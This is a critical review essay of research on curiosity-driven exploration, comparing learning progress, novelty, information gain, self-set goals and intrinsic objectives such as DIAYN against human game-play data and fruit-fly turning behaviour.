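Neither group as a whole appeared to seek learning progress. People with a goal spent more than a third of their time on the family that had no rule. The instructions may have misled them, since people asked to learn about all four families will probably assume that each has something to learn. People without a goal preferred the easiest family, which offers little progress after the first few rounds. They had to complete all 250 rounds, and some may have chosen the easiest family because it was the least tiring.

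To find out what individuals were doing, the researchers gave each family a value, U, and used softmax to turn the values into choice probabilities:

U = w_PC · PC + w_LP · LP

PC is the proportion of correct guesses in the last 15 rounds with that family. LP, the measure of progress, is the absolute difference between the proportion correct in the first ten of those rounds and in the last nine, which overlap by four rounds. Suppose a person gets three of six guesses right, then works out the rule and gets the next nine right. PC is 12/15, or 0.80, and LP is |0.70 − 1.00|, or 0.30. After six more correct guesses, LP is zero.

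Ten and colleagues fitted this model to the 365 people who had mastered at least one family, where mastery meant getting 13 out of 15 guesses right. They compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The model with both terms averaged 492, against 693 for random choice. This corresponds to a probability of about 38% for the family a person actually chose, compared with 25% under random choice. The model also beat those with only one of the two terms, and had the lowest AIC for 71% of people with a goal and 74% of people without one. Its average lead over each person's next-best model was about 22 points, which made each of the 250 choices roughly 5% more probable.

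The better fit shows that changes in score help predict choices, but not that people were drawn to improvement. Either weight in the model could be negative. After the researchers rescaled each person's two weights so that their squares added up to one, the progress weight averaged just 0.08 without a goal and 0.06 with one, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both groups. Because the rescaled weights lie between −1 and 1, many must have been negative to produce that average and spread. People with negative progress weights avoided families on which their score was changing, and the combined model can fit them best too. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* makes the related point that group-level results may obscure the mechanisms behind exploration unless researchers account for individual differences.

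The progress formula uses an absolute value, so it also counts lucky and unlucky streaks as progress. LP averages about 0.14 for someone who guesses at random, however long they play, and is zero for a family they always get right. A player who sought only LP would therefore choose the random family over one they had mastered, although the main reason for seeking progress is to avoid unlearnable activities.

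Ten and colleagues report that some people used progress as the theory suggests. They compared people who had a strongly positive progress weight and little interest in PC with people who sought low scores and had little interest in progress. Both groups liked hard families, but the progress-driven group spent less of their time on the random family, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the other group. This is the study's best evidence for the theory. However, the researchers sorted people by weights fitted to the same choices, and mastery could have caused the high progress weights. A person who happens to find the rule for the hardest family while playing it gets a jump in score, which can make them look progress-driven.

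### Leaving and choosing in hide-and-seek

*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) treats whether to leave the current activity and where to go next as separate decisions. In the study's online game, three characters took turns hiding behind a long hedge. A player clicked on a character, guessed where it would reappear, and saw where it did. One character's position varied widely around a usual hiding place that rarely changed, another stayed close to a usual place that changed often, and the third was in between. The analysis covers 55 adults, who played 74 rounds on average. Players received no reward for good guesses and no instructions about how to find the characters.

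The researchers measured progress with a simulated learner that estimates where each character tends to hide. After a surprising result, it considers whether the hiding place has moved, and if that seems likely, it revises its estimate more. They fitted its learning rate to the players' guesses. Two quantities then follow from its errors:

progress = previous error − latest error

expected progress = latest error − error expected next time

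If the learner misses by 20 units and then by 8, its progress is 12. If it expects to miss by 5 next time, its expected progress is 3. Unlike the measure in the monster game, this one counts getting worse as negative progress.

People were more likely to stay with a character while they were making progress. A one-standard-deviation increase in progress reduced the odds of leaving by about 12%. Time, which the researchers included to represent people who leave at random, had a much stronger effect. Novelty, measured by how little a person had played with a character, had no clear effect on leaving.

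Novelty mattered when people chose their next character. If two characters were otherwise equal, being one standard deviation more novel raised a character's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 71%. The same advantage in expected progress raised it to 56%. The effect of novelty faded as the game went on. The analysis leaves out each person's first visit to a character, because expected progress cannot be calculated before that visit.

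A player who stays after good guesses and leaves after bad ones would also seem to follow progress, since progress is high when the latest error is small. If errors vary randomly around a steady average, the correlation between progress and the latest error is -0.71. The analysis of leaving did not include the latest error as a separate predictor, so we can't tell how much of the 12% effect comes from liking success. Poli and colleagues checked that their fitting method could recover the learning rate from simulated data, but this doesn't show that it can recover the motive.

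They later gave the same game to young children on a touchscreen (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024, *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*). They analysed 87 children, who played for about four minutes on average. This time they included the size of the error, which had no clear effect on either decision. When choosing where to go next, children favoured characters that were more novel and those that offered more progress. The evidence for progress is thin (odds ratio 1.42, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.99).

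Like the adults, children whose errors shrank over time were less likely to leave while they were making progress. Children who did not improve tended to stay with familiar characters and to leave when their progress was higher. One sentence in the results reverses this finding about leaving, but the coefficient and the discussion both support it as stated here. Poli and colleagues suggest that familiar situations may attract some children because they feel in control there. The group as a whole showed no significant improvement, so many children had little progress to follow, and the simulated learner's figures for them may largely reflect chance.

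### Formulas that disagree

The adult studies of monsters and hide-and-seek both support learning progress, but their formulas predict opposite behaviour when a person starts to do worse. A falling score makes an activity more attractive if progress is measured as an absolute value, and less attractive if it is measured as a signed difference. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for the absolute version because a learner should return to a skill that is slipping or a task that has changed. They cite an experiment by Collins and Koechlin, in which people made exploratory responses 5% of the time while the rules were stable and 40% of the time three or four trials after the rules changed, and a study of mental arithmetic by Sayalı and colleagues, in which the absolute version explained behaviour better. They accept that no standard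 formula exists and call for experiments that compare the versions on the same task.

Even an accurate record of performance can miss progress. Someone trying combinations on a lock fails every time until the end, but each failure rules out one combination. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people take this hidden progress into account. In each of 144 rounds, 175 students chose one of six potions to make and tried a recipe for it. Ingredients had to go in the right order, which gave 12 possible recipes for the simpler potions and 24 for the others. The researchers calculated

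share of recipes left = 1 − recipes tried / recipes possible

and set it to zero once the player had found the right one. After three failures with a simple potion, it is 0.75, and after eleven it is 0.08. A measure based on performance hardly changes in that time.

A model that combined performance with this share best described 63% of participants, while one that combined performance with ordinary learning progress best described 12%. A version of the first model that also accounted for how the recipes were related best described another 22%. Molinaro and colleagues checked that their method could identify the right model in simulated data. They also found that adding a general tendency to repeat choices did not change the result.

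On average, people chose potions they had not yet made successfully but were close to solving. This could be progress-seeking, but someone who picks a potion and sticks with it until they succeed would behave in much the same way. The same choices are weak evidence for learning progress if we assume that learners only watch their score, but strong evidence if we assume that they remember what they have tried.

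### Enjoyment in video games

*Leveling up fun* (Brändle, Wu and Schulz, 2025) looked for signs of learning progress in three games in which players design levels for one another. The data covered 7,994 levels of the puzzle game Robozzle, 138,662 tracks in the racing game Trackmania and 115,032 levels of Super Mario Maker, with nearly 1.8 million votes in total. In all three games, players rated levels of intermediate difficulty highest.

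The measures behind this result vary in quality. Robozzle players rated difficulty themselves, and Brändle and colleagues warn that players may call a level intermediate because they enjoyed it. For Trackmania, the researchers counted the awards each track received, so a track could score highly just because many people had played it. Super Mario Maker has the best measure of difficulty, the share of players who failed to finish a level, but the pattern there was less clear. Very easy levels were also popular, and players liked levels that were about as hard as the designer's label led them to expect.

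None of these data sets includes the histories of individual players, so the researchers could not measure anyone's progress. They ran two experiments instead, in which people received a fixed payment for ten minutes and could move on whenever they liked. In one, 98 people guessed the next number from machines whose output varied a little or a lot. In the other, 44 people uncovered values on grids that ranged from smooth to rough, where neighbouring tiles had unrelated values. In both tasks, simulated learners and human players stayed longest at intermediate difficulty.

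But in both games, people preferred an easier level than the one that offered the longest-lasting progress. The simulated number-guesser kept learning longest from machines with a variance of 10 or 100, while people stayed longest with a variance of 1. On the grids, the simulated learner kept improving longest at smoothness values of 2 and 4, while people stayed longest at 8, where the learner had quickly finished learning. The mismatch is not decisive for the number game, because the simulated peak moves if the learner starts with different expectations. Still, it is what one would expect if people wanted to succeed as well as to learn. People also stayed longer on grids with higher numbers, although the points were worth nothing.

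Brändle and colleagues point to a more direct test, a preregistered study by Cutting and colleagues. Its software adjusted a game's difficulty so that players had little sense of improving, and the usual link between balanced difficulty and enjoyment did not appear. This supports the view that progress matters more than difficulty, although an experiment in which enjoyment rose and fell with progress would be stronger evidence than a missing effect. Enjoyment is also not the same as exploration, since a player may enjoy a level and still try something different next.

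### From a menu to a space

The monster families, hidden characters and potions were all presented in menus, where each activity had a label, was one click away and gave immediate feedback. In an unfamiliar game, players have to decide what counts as an activity. A player who treats all doors as one puzzle will see steady progress with doors, while one who treats each door as a separate puzzle may see none. Oudeyer and colleagues' robot had to solve this problem by sorting its experience into regions. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent agent, MAGELLAN, that uses a language model's knowledge to predict its learning progress on different goals. To fit learning progress to human play, researchers would have to guess how each player divides the game into activities.

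They would also need a model of planning, since players may have to get through a dull stretch to reach the most learnable part of a game. In these experiments, people could start any activity immediately, so the models only had to compare current values.

A bigger difficulty is that these formulas need a record of past performance, and in a new game nearly everything is untried. The monster game therefore had to make everyone play each family 15 times before the free choices began, and the hide-and-seek analysis had to drop first visits. In *The Curious U*, Ten and colleagues similarly criticize the theories they review for assuming a fixed set of known tasks and not explaining how a learner finds new ones.

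Poli and colleagues describe an experiment with a much larger menu, in which Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014) let adults choose among 64 small games and asked them how much they were improving. Their answers were unrelated to what they chose next. Participants tended to move from easier games to harder ones and preferred games they had not played before. Poli and colleagues reasonably object that self-reports measure progress imprecisely. But a person facing 64 games has no record of progress on most of them, though they can tell from the start which ones are new.

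## Unfamiliar arcade games: prior knowledge and self-set goals

Players of an unfamiliar arcade game have to work out what the objects on the screen are and which ones to go for. The strongest argument against any single general objective is that players use prior knowledge to do this. On this view, they recognise a key, decide to get it and take the shortest way there. A formula for novelty or information gain then adds little, because their knowledge of keys already predicts where they will go.

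There is strong evidence that prior knowledge guides how people explore unfamiliar arcade games, but much weaker evidence that no general principle determines which goals they set. The best-developed model of how people learn these games relies on a form of information gain.

### The same game with different pictures

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, takes a key and reaches a door. They then redrew the game to hide different kinds of visual information, keeping the layout and the shortest solution the same. In another version, they changed how the ladders worked. Each version had 120 players, who earned $1 for finishing. The researchers told players to finish as quickly as possible but didn't tell them what they had to do to finish.

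The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited | States per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 | 1,670 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 | 1,650 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 | 1,680 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 | 1,500 |
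| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 | 1,540 |
| Disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 | 1,540 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 | 1,590 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 | 1,350 |

Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes. The time for the slowest version probably understates its difficulty, because many people gave up and the researchers had to raise the payment to $2.25.

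In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. A player who knows what keys are for and wants to finish will fetch the key first, but one seeking only novelty has no reason to prefer an unvisited key to an unvisited door. The decoys slowed people further, which suggests that players head for whatever stands out from the background, even without recognisable pictures.

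Dubey and colleagues also checked whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see. They trained ICM, the surprise-seeking algorithm from the Atari comparison, on a smaller game with similar changes. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or what the player could stand on made no significant difference to ICM, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike.

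These results are a serious problem for objectives calculated only from visits and outcomes. The versions that changed only the pictures had the same rules and layout, so visit counts alone would give a player the same reasons to go left or right in each. But people behaved differently, just as Little Alchemy players stopped favouring empowering combinations when the elements lost their meaning. Information gain and empowerment, however, depend on the player's beliefs, which the pictures change. For example, someone who recognises spikes expects to learn little by jumping on them. The experiment therefore rules out a player who starts with no knowledge, but players may still use what they know to seek information.

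Totals are misleading here too. Players with no visual cues visited nine times as many states as players of the original game, but they were mostly lost and visited slightly fewer new states per minute.

Prior knowledge can also cut exploration short. In another of the group's games, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, and walked the robot straight to the princess. This ended the game before they found any of the rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. A novelty-seeker would have explored first. These players apparently assumed the goal was to reach the princess, though people without a task to complete might have explored too.

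### A player that learns rules about objects

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) built some of this knowledge into an artificial player called EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent). EMPA assumes that a game contains different kinds of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that things happen when objects touch. It has to learn how each kind moves, what happens when two kinds meet, and what wins or loses the game.

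A complete set of such rules is a theory, θ. EMPA scores theories by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | θ, actions taken) · p(θ)

EMPA starts by treating all theories as equally probable. A theory stays probable if it explains every collision so far and predicts no effects that failed to occur, but a wrong prediction removes nearly all of its probability. With ten kinds of objects there are more than 10³⁷ possible theories, so EMPA scores the parts of a theory separately. For example, it can learn what the red blocks do without reconsidering how the green ones move.

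Suppose a level contains the player's character, walls, one blue square and several red ones. EMPA lists the pairs of kinds of object it has not yet seen touch and makes each contact a goal. It might plan a path to the blue square, touch it and see it disappear into the character's inventory. Touching a red square then becomes a goal again, even if one has already blocked the way, because carrying something may change the result. This is how EMPA discovers that a key opens a door. It also tries to remove all the objects of any kind it knows it can remove, in case that wins the game.

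To reach a goal, EMPA uses its most probable theory as a simulator and searches through imagined sequences of moves. It gives extra value to partial progress, such as collecting one diamond out of five, and to getting closer to the next diamond. It discards imagined states that add nothing new to those already searched, so it uses a kind of novelty to plan, although novelty is not its goal. It plans again if the real game departs from the simulation in a way that matters.

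### Information about rules instead of screens

The number of contacts to try depends on how many kinds of objects there are, not on the size of the board. Five kinds give ten pairs of different kinds. On a 20-by-20 board, the character and one movable block can be in 159,600 arrangements, and an agent that treats every screen as a new state would have something to learn in each.

EMPA considers 14 kinds of effect, such as destroying an object, picking it up or teleporting it. If exactly one applied to each pair of object types, and all were equally likely beforehand, the first contact would provide log₂ 14 = 3.8 bits of information and the second would provide none. A player who bumps into one wall therefore learns what happens on contact with every wall in the game. EMPA seeks information gain over rules in this sense, but it uses untried contacts as a shortcut instead of calculating the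 gain for each possible action. The shortcut works because EMPA's theories assume that the same contact in the same circumstances always has the same effect.

The shortcut also makes information gain hard to distinguish from novelty. An agent that sought novelty by pursuing contact between kinds of objects it had not yet seen touch would set the same contact goals. EMPA's success is therefore stronger evidence about what people keep track of than about which of these two quantities they value.

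People may also need more than one contact to learn a rule. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026), a later study of different games, found that players recognised a mechanism an average of 90.8 actions after it first operated. Some of this delay may come from the method, which relied on what players said and did.

### How closely EMPA matched people

Tsividis and colleagues had 300 people play six games each from a set of 90, so that 20 people played each game. In one game, players push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. Every object was a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key by its shape, and the colours varied between players. The researchers explained only the controls and the system of levels, and told people to work out how each game worked in order to play well. Players earned $3.50, plus up to $1 for performance.

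The main comparison was learning efficiency:

(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

Winning four of five levels in 400 steps gives an efficiency of 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human figure in 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people in about two thirds of the games. Double DQN, an older deep-learning agent without this built-in knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games.

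A tenfold margin either way is wide, and two players can be equally efficient while exploring differently, so the researchers also compared what players touched. In 78 games, they sorted objects by whether they helped a player win or score, were needed along the way, did harm or did nothing. EMPA divided its contacts among these groups much as people did, while Double DQN spent most of its time bumping into walls and other neutral objects. People and EMPA both took short, direct paths to particular objects and touched deadly ones only a few times.

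This is good evidence that people explore by visiting objects, but weaker evidence about why, because the measure counts contacts made to learn something together with contacts made to win. Double DQN is also a weak comparison, and Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that it was never a serious account of human learning. EMPA failed at many games when they replaced its exploration goals with random actions, but random exploration is not a competing motive. A more informative comparison would be a model that has EMPA's knowledge of objects and its planner but seeks novelty or empowerment instead.

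One difference between EMPA and people favours self-set goals. After finding a way to win, EMPA sometimes kept looking for others, while people tended to stick with the one they had found. Tsividis and colleagues explain that people know games usually have only one winning condition. The bonus for good play also gave people a reason to stop looking.

Brain scans support the idea that people learn theories of this kind. In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) linked prefrontal regions to the theory a player currently holds, and regions further back in the brain to updates of that theory. This is evidence about how people learn a game's rules, but it doesn't explain why they choose to investigate one object before another.

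### What players said they were doing

In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) describe hypothesis-driven exploration as thinking of possibilities and then acting to tell them apart, and cite theory-based reinforcement learning as an implementation. Liu and colleagues' recordings of people asked to think aloud while playing unfamiliar games show how much human exploration fits this description. The games were made of coloured grids and had no stated rules or goal. Liu and colleagues analysed 144 completed games by 64 players. A language model labelled the purpose of each stretch of play, and a researcher checked 30 of the labels and agreed with all of them.

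Players pursued a goal in 47.2% of their actions, gathered information in 9.1% and did both in 28.4%. When they sought information, they tested a specific idea in 49.2% of cases and explored something unfamiliar without a specific idea in 40.6%. For example, one player said they did not know what some new purple objects were, then clicked on them. Exploring without a hypothesis is closer than testing one to EMPA's rule of touching whatever is untried.

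Actions with mixed purposes complicate fitting an objective. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the games, attributes the moves that the best first attempts took beyond the shortest solution to exploration and learning. But a player who tries to connect two shapes and "see what happens" is both working towards a goal and running an experiment, so the same move would support either explanation.

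The share of goal-directed actions is also likely to be higher here than in free play, because the researchers told people to try to win and analysed only games that players completed. Someone who spent an hour moving blocks around for fun without solving anything would not appear in the results.

### Goals that people invent

A player may also set a goal unrelated to winning and get satisfaction from reaching it. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, put people in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a game with a scoring system. They collected 98 usable games and translated each into a short program that checks what a player did and returns a score. In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

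People used a good deal of common sense in their games. They threw balls and stacked blocks, a few threw blocks, and nobody stacked balls. The five most common program components made up 47.5% of all uses, while half of the 126 distinct components appeared only once. People apparently combine familiar components and occasionally add something original.

Davidson and colleagues then built a program that invents games. It scores a candidate game on 89 features, such as whether its parts belong together and whether the actions are physically plausible, and searches for varied games with high scores. A new group of 100 people rated the results. Games with the same broad structure as a human game were not rated significantly differently from human games. Games with structures that no participant had used scored 1.4 points lower than human games on a five-point scale of human-likeness.

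So a model can produce plausible human goals without calculating novelty, information gain or any of the other objectives. This is the best evidence for treating goals as an explanation in their own right. However, the researchers paid people to invent games, so their study shows that people can set such goals but not how often they do so unprompted. The model also predicts what kinds of goals people invent, not which one a particular player will choose next. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding curiosity, empowerment, information gain, novelty and learning progress as higher-level influences on that choice.

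Separate evidence suggests that reaching an arbitrary goal can work as a reward. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that people can learn from new, abstract images that represent success at a goal. They learned less well from these images than from ordinary rewards, however, so a self-set goal is not equivalent to one.

### What chooses the goal?

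An obvious objection is that saying players invent their own goals doesn't explain why a player would choose to reach the door rather than collect every coin or die as quickly as possible. If researchers can name any goal after seeing what the player did, they can explain any action without being able to predict it.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, accepts that people create their own goals and proposes a general objective for choosing among them. The player gets a reward of 1 for reaching the chosen goal g, worth less the longer it takes. The value of pursuing it from state s is then V_g(s), and the player's current estimate of that value is V̂_g(s). Gershman's candidate is expected prediction error:

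U_g(s) = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s)

A door the player has opened many times might be worth 0.9, and the player knows it, so U is zero. A ledge the player knows is out of reach also scores zero. Another ledge might be worth 0.6 while the player expects 0.2, so U is 0.4 and this ledge is the best goal of the three. Once the player has mastered the jump, the player's estimate matches the ledge's true value and U falls to zero.

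This is close to learning progress, applied to self-set goals. Gershman cites the monster and hide-and-seek experiments in support. Unlike in the absolute-value version of learning progress, only goals that turn out better than expected are attractive.

The difficulty is that players don't know the true value of a goal they haven't mastered. To choose the second ledge, they must anticipate doing better than they currently expect, and Gershman has to assume that their estimates change slowly enough for the gap to last. The paper presents the theory as unfinished and leaves open whether it can predict which goals people choose.

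Gershman also discusses experiments by Chu and Schulz with children aged four and five. When adults asked the children to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach, but when invited to play a game to get the pencil, they tended to choose one they had to jump for. In another experiment, children asked to fetch stickers walked straight to them, but most of those asked to play followed a spiral on the floor. These results show that a change of goal can reverse which action is sensible, but not that expected prediction error produced the new goal, since a child may jump because jumping is fun.

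The claim that goal choice needs an objective can also be true but empty, because a softmax rule can reproduce any pattern of choices. If a player goes for the key 70% of the time, the door 20% and a ladder 10%, a softmax rule with β at 1 reproduces these choices exactly when each option's value is the logarithm of its probability. The claim has content only if researchers fix the formula for these values in advance and it predicts goals in games it was not fitted to. Otherwise, people may be choosing goals they learned from other games, such as rescuing princesses, without maximising any general quantity.

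### Evidence that could separate the two views

In a direct test, researchers would ask players what they are trying to do and what they think would happen if they tried each alternative. From these answers, they could calculate the novelty, expected information and expected progress of every goal. They would fit weights for these three quantities in one game, then use them to predict players' goals in another game with different pictures and rules. The predictions should hold if players choose goals using a general objective. If players rely on learned associations instead, they should choose a treasure chest over a plain tile even when they expect to learn equally little from both.

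The potion experiment by Molinaro and colleagues came fairly close to this, since players chose which goals to pursue and got no external reward for reaching them. But the experiment supplied all six goals, so it could not show where goals come from or whether the same measure would work in another game.

A player's choice of route offers a different test. Suppose a player has decided to fetch a key and can reach it by two equally long paths, one familiar and one through unseen rooms. A player who cares only about the key should have no preference, while one who also values novelty at each step should choose the unseen rooms. Lengthening the unfamiliar path would then measure how much they value that novelty.

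Researchers could also explain all the rules and let people carry on playing. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *DiG-bench* with a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 70 text games with hidden rules and objectives. Given the rules and winning conditions, it won 69 games instead of 18 and almost stopped using the practice area for experiments. It had been told to complete the levels, so it had little reason to keep experimenting. A person with no assigned goal might lose interest, which would suggest that they had been playing to learn the rules. If they instead started building towers or trying to lose as quickly as possible, learning the rules could not be their only motive.

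## Fruit flies and zebrafish: objectives tested against behaviour and brain activity

A fruit fly walking in the dark has no instructions, payment or experience of games, whereas human players already know about keys and doors, and researchers often pay them for playing well or tell them to win. Researchers can also record from much of a small animal's brain while it moves. This allows a second test, because an agent with the right objective should resemble the animal in its internal activity as well as its behaviour.

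*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compared nine real flies with agents trained on 20 intrinsic objectives in a simulated fly body. The best match was DIAYN, an objective related to empowerment that rewards an agent for developing varied, recognisable behaviours. No study of human players has compared so many objectives. But the test favoured DIAYN for reasons that may have little to do with what motivates flies, and an earlier zebrafish study from the same group found that a different objective matched best.

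Flies are also an imperfect model of people exploring a new game, because flies inherit many of their behaviours and a fly on a ball in the dark has almost nothing to discover.

### Nine flies and 20 objectives

The fly recordings come from *Neural correlates of future volitional action in Drosophila* (Brezovec, Berger and colleagues, 2023). The researchers held each fly's head still above a small ball floating on air, so the fly could walk in place while they imaged its brain. In the Inferior Posterior Slope, activity in the left and right halves of the brain diverged more than ten seconds before a turn, and the difference predicted which way the fly would turn. Kutscher and colleagues used half an hour of data from each of nine flies, with 3,786 turns in total.

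Every tenth of a second, their agents chose one of seven movements: forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop or groom. Fixed programs based on recordings of real flies then moved the legs. The agents trained in arenas with obstacles and smells, and their only reward came from the intrinsic objective. After 50 million choices per objective, the researchers switched off learning and put each agent on a virtual ball, without sight or smell, for nine half-hour runs.

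The objectives fall into three families: curiosity, entropy and competency. The seven curiosity objectives reward quantities such as surprise, novelty, information gain and learning progress. The three entropy objectives reward varied experience. The ten competency objectives are four versions of empowerment and six methods that learn skills, including DIAYN.

### How DIAYN works

DIAYN stands for "Diversity Is All You Need". Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced it for artificial agents, without flies in mind. It maximises

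I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

where S is what the agent senses, Z is a skill and A is a movement. Each skill starts as an arbitrary number. At the beginning of a training episode, the program picks one of 50 numbers at random and feeds it to the agent along with its senses. A second network, which never receives the number, tries to guess it from the agent's senses. In the fly study, the agent's reward at each step is

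r = log q(z | s) + log 50

where q is the probability that the second network gives to the correct number. If the network has no idea, q is 1/50 and the reward is zero. If q is 1/2, the reward is 3.2, and if the network is certain, it is 3.9.

Suppose skills 7 and 12 both make the agent walk straight ahead. The second network can't tell them apart, so on average it can give the correct skill a probability of at most 1/2, and the reward for each skill falls about 0.7 below its maximum. The agent does better if skill 7 becomes circling left and skill 12 becomes grooming. The −H(Z | S) term rewards this difference. H(Z) is constant because all 50 skill numbers are equally likely. The last term rewards unpredictable movement within a skill, but the researchers gave it a weight of only 0.001.

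The mutual information between skills and senses resembles empowerment, with whole habits in place of single actions, but the resulting behaviour can be very different. An agent seeking empowerment looks for situations with many options, while a DIAYN agent can earn the full reward by circling left for an entire episode, as long as its other skills produce different behaviour.

### Which agents resembled the flies

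Kutscher and colleagues counted a turn whenever the ball's rotation peaked above 200 degrees per second. They trained a decoder, a simple statistical model, to predict the direction of each turn from average internal activity between 15 and 8 seconds beforehand. They used activity in the Inferior Posterior Slope for the flies and in the neural networks for the agents. Another decoder used only the ball's speed and rotation in the same period. Each decoder's score is the average of its accuracy on left turns and its accuracy on right turns, so guessing gives 50%.

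Turning bias is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right turns to left turns. It is 0 for a walker that turns right and left equally often, and about 3 for one that turns right 20 times as often as left. The table gives its average and standard deviation across flies or runs.

| | Left turns | Right turns | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from movement | Turning bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
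| Flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5% | 60.5% | 0.17 ± 1.90 |
| DIAYN | 894 | 785 | 82.1% | 74.7% | −0.37 ± 2.27 |
| NGU (two kinds of novelty) | 76 | 121 | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.38 ± 1.46 (six runs) |
| γ-Progress (learning progress) | 10,320 | 295 | 60.3% | 72.4% | −3.78 ± 0.96 |
| APT (state entropy) | 252 | 534 | 51.6% | 53.4% | 0.79 ± 0.27 |
| MAX (information gain) | 4 | 18,486 | 50.0% | 92.2% | 5.14 (one run) |
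| Potential empowerment | 63 | 4,850 | 50.0% | 50.8% | 4.39 ± 0.31 |
| ICM (surprise) | 0 | 14,997 | – | – | – |
| RND (novelty) | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Untrained DIAYN network | 195 | 189 | 53.9% | 52.3% | −0.05 ± 0.34 |

Nine of the 20 agents could not get a decoding score, because three never turned and six turned only one way. Among the rest, only DIAYN and NGU (Never Give Up) approached or exceeded the flies' 66.5%. NGU multiplies a reward for situations unfamiliar within the current episode by a reward for situations unfamiliar over the agent's lifetime. NGU, the runner-up, is therefore similar to the novelty-seeker that best fitted people in the image maze, although plain RND never turned.

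All four versions of empowerment did badly. Potential empowerment, the closest to the standard definition, turned right in 99% of cases. Forward empowerment, which resembles the realised empowerment of the Atari study, made 10,212 left turns and four right turns. Empowerment gain, which rewards increases in control, turned right about 500 times a minute. Process empowerment never turned. The other five skill-learning methods did little better. Three turned only one way, and the other two had decoding scores close to guessing. The result therefore favours DIAYN in particular, not empowerment or the competency family as a whole.

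### Why so many agents went round in circles

An agent's failure on the ball doesn't necessarily mean that its objective is wrong for flies. As a control, Kutscher and colleagues trained an agent to find the source of a smell until its performance had roughly levelled off. On the ball, without sight or smell, this agent made 10,541 right turns and no left turns, though it could evidently steer when it had those senses. The curiosity agents had also trained with sight and smell, so losing them may be why they went in circles too.

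The researchers trained each agent only once, and an agent that circled right might have circled left, or not at all, with a different random start. They also trained the networks that calculate most of the rewards for only about 245 learning steps each. This matters especially for curiosity, because if a network has barely begun to learn what happens next, its errors are a poor guide to what an experienced animal would find surprising.

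The fixed set of movements could also affect the ranking. With left and right turns built in, an agent can easily develop recognisable habits such as circling one way or the other. The ranking might differ if agents had to learn to control their own legs. Kutscher and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed set limits what their agents can do, and suggest having agents learn the movements and how to choose between them at the same time.

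### Predicting a turn from a habit

DIAYN's 82.1% is 15.6 percentage points above the flies' score, and Kutscher and colleagues count this as matching or exceeding the animals. That criterion makes the comparison one-sided, since an agent can be too predictable to be a good model of a fly. If the aim is resemblance, NGU's 65.4% is much closer. Still, a higher score is not a serious objection to an agent by itself, because brain recordings contain noise that artificial networks lack.

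The researchers partly address this by comparing ratios. Dividing the accuracy of predictions from internal activity by the accuracy of predictions from movement gives 1.10 for both the flies and DIAYN, and 0.99 for NGU. However, an agent with accuracies of 55% and 50% would also have a ratio of 1.10, even though predictions from its movements would be no better than guessing and those from its internal activity only slightly better. Subtracting the 50% expected by chance from both accuracies before dividing gives 1.57 for the flies and 1.30 for DIAYN, so the close match depends on how one calculates the ratio.

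DIAYN may also have scored highly because the decoder could recognise which skill the agent was using. The network received the same skill number throughout each half-hour run, and the decoder was trained on turns from all nine runs together. If half the skills turned left ten times for every right turn and the other half did the reverse, a decoder that recognised the skill would be right 91% of the time without detecting any plan for a particular turn. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that the activity reflects an ongoing strategy. Their control analysis supports this, because the accuracy of predicting turns from the agent's raw body senses, such as joint angles, was 79.1%, only three percentage points lower than from its internal activity.

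The same problem could affect the fly data. One fly turned left 140 times and right twice, while another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. Based on the published counts, always predicting each fly's more common direction scores 61% without any brain data. The better average brain activity identifies the fly, the more the decoder could rely on these biases. Decoding each fly and each run separately would remove the problem.

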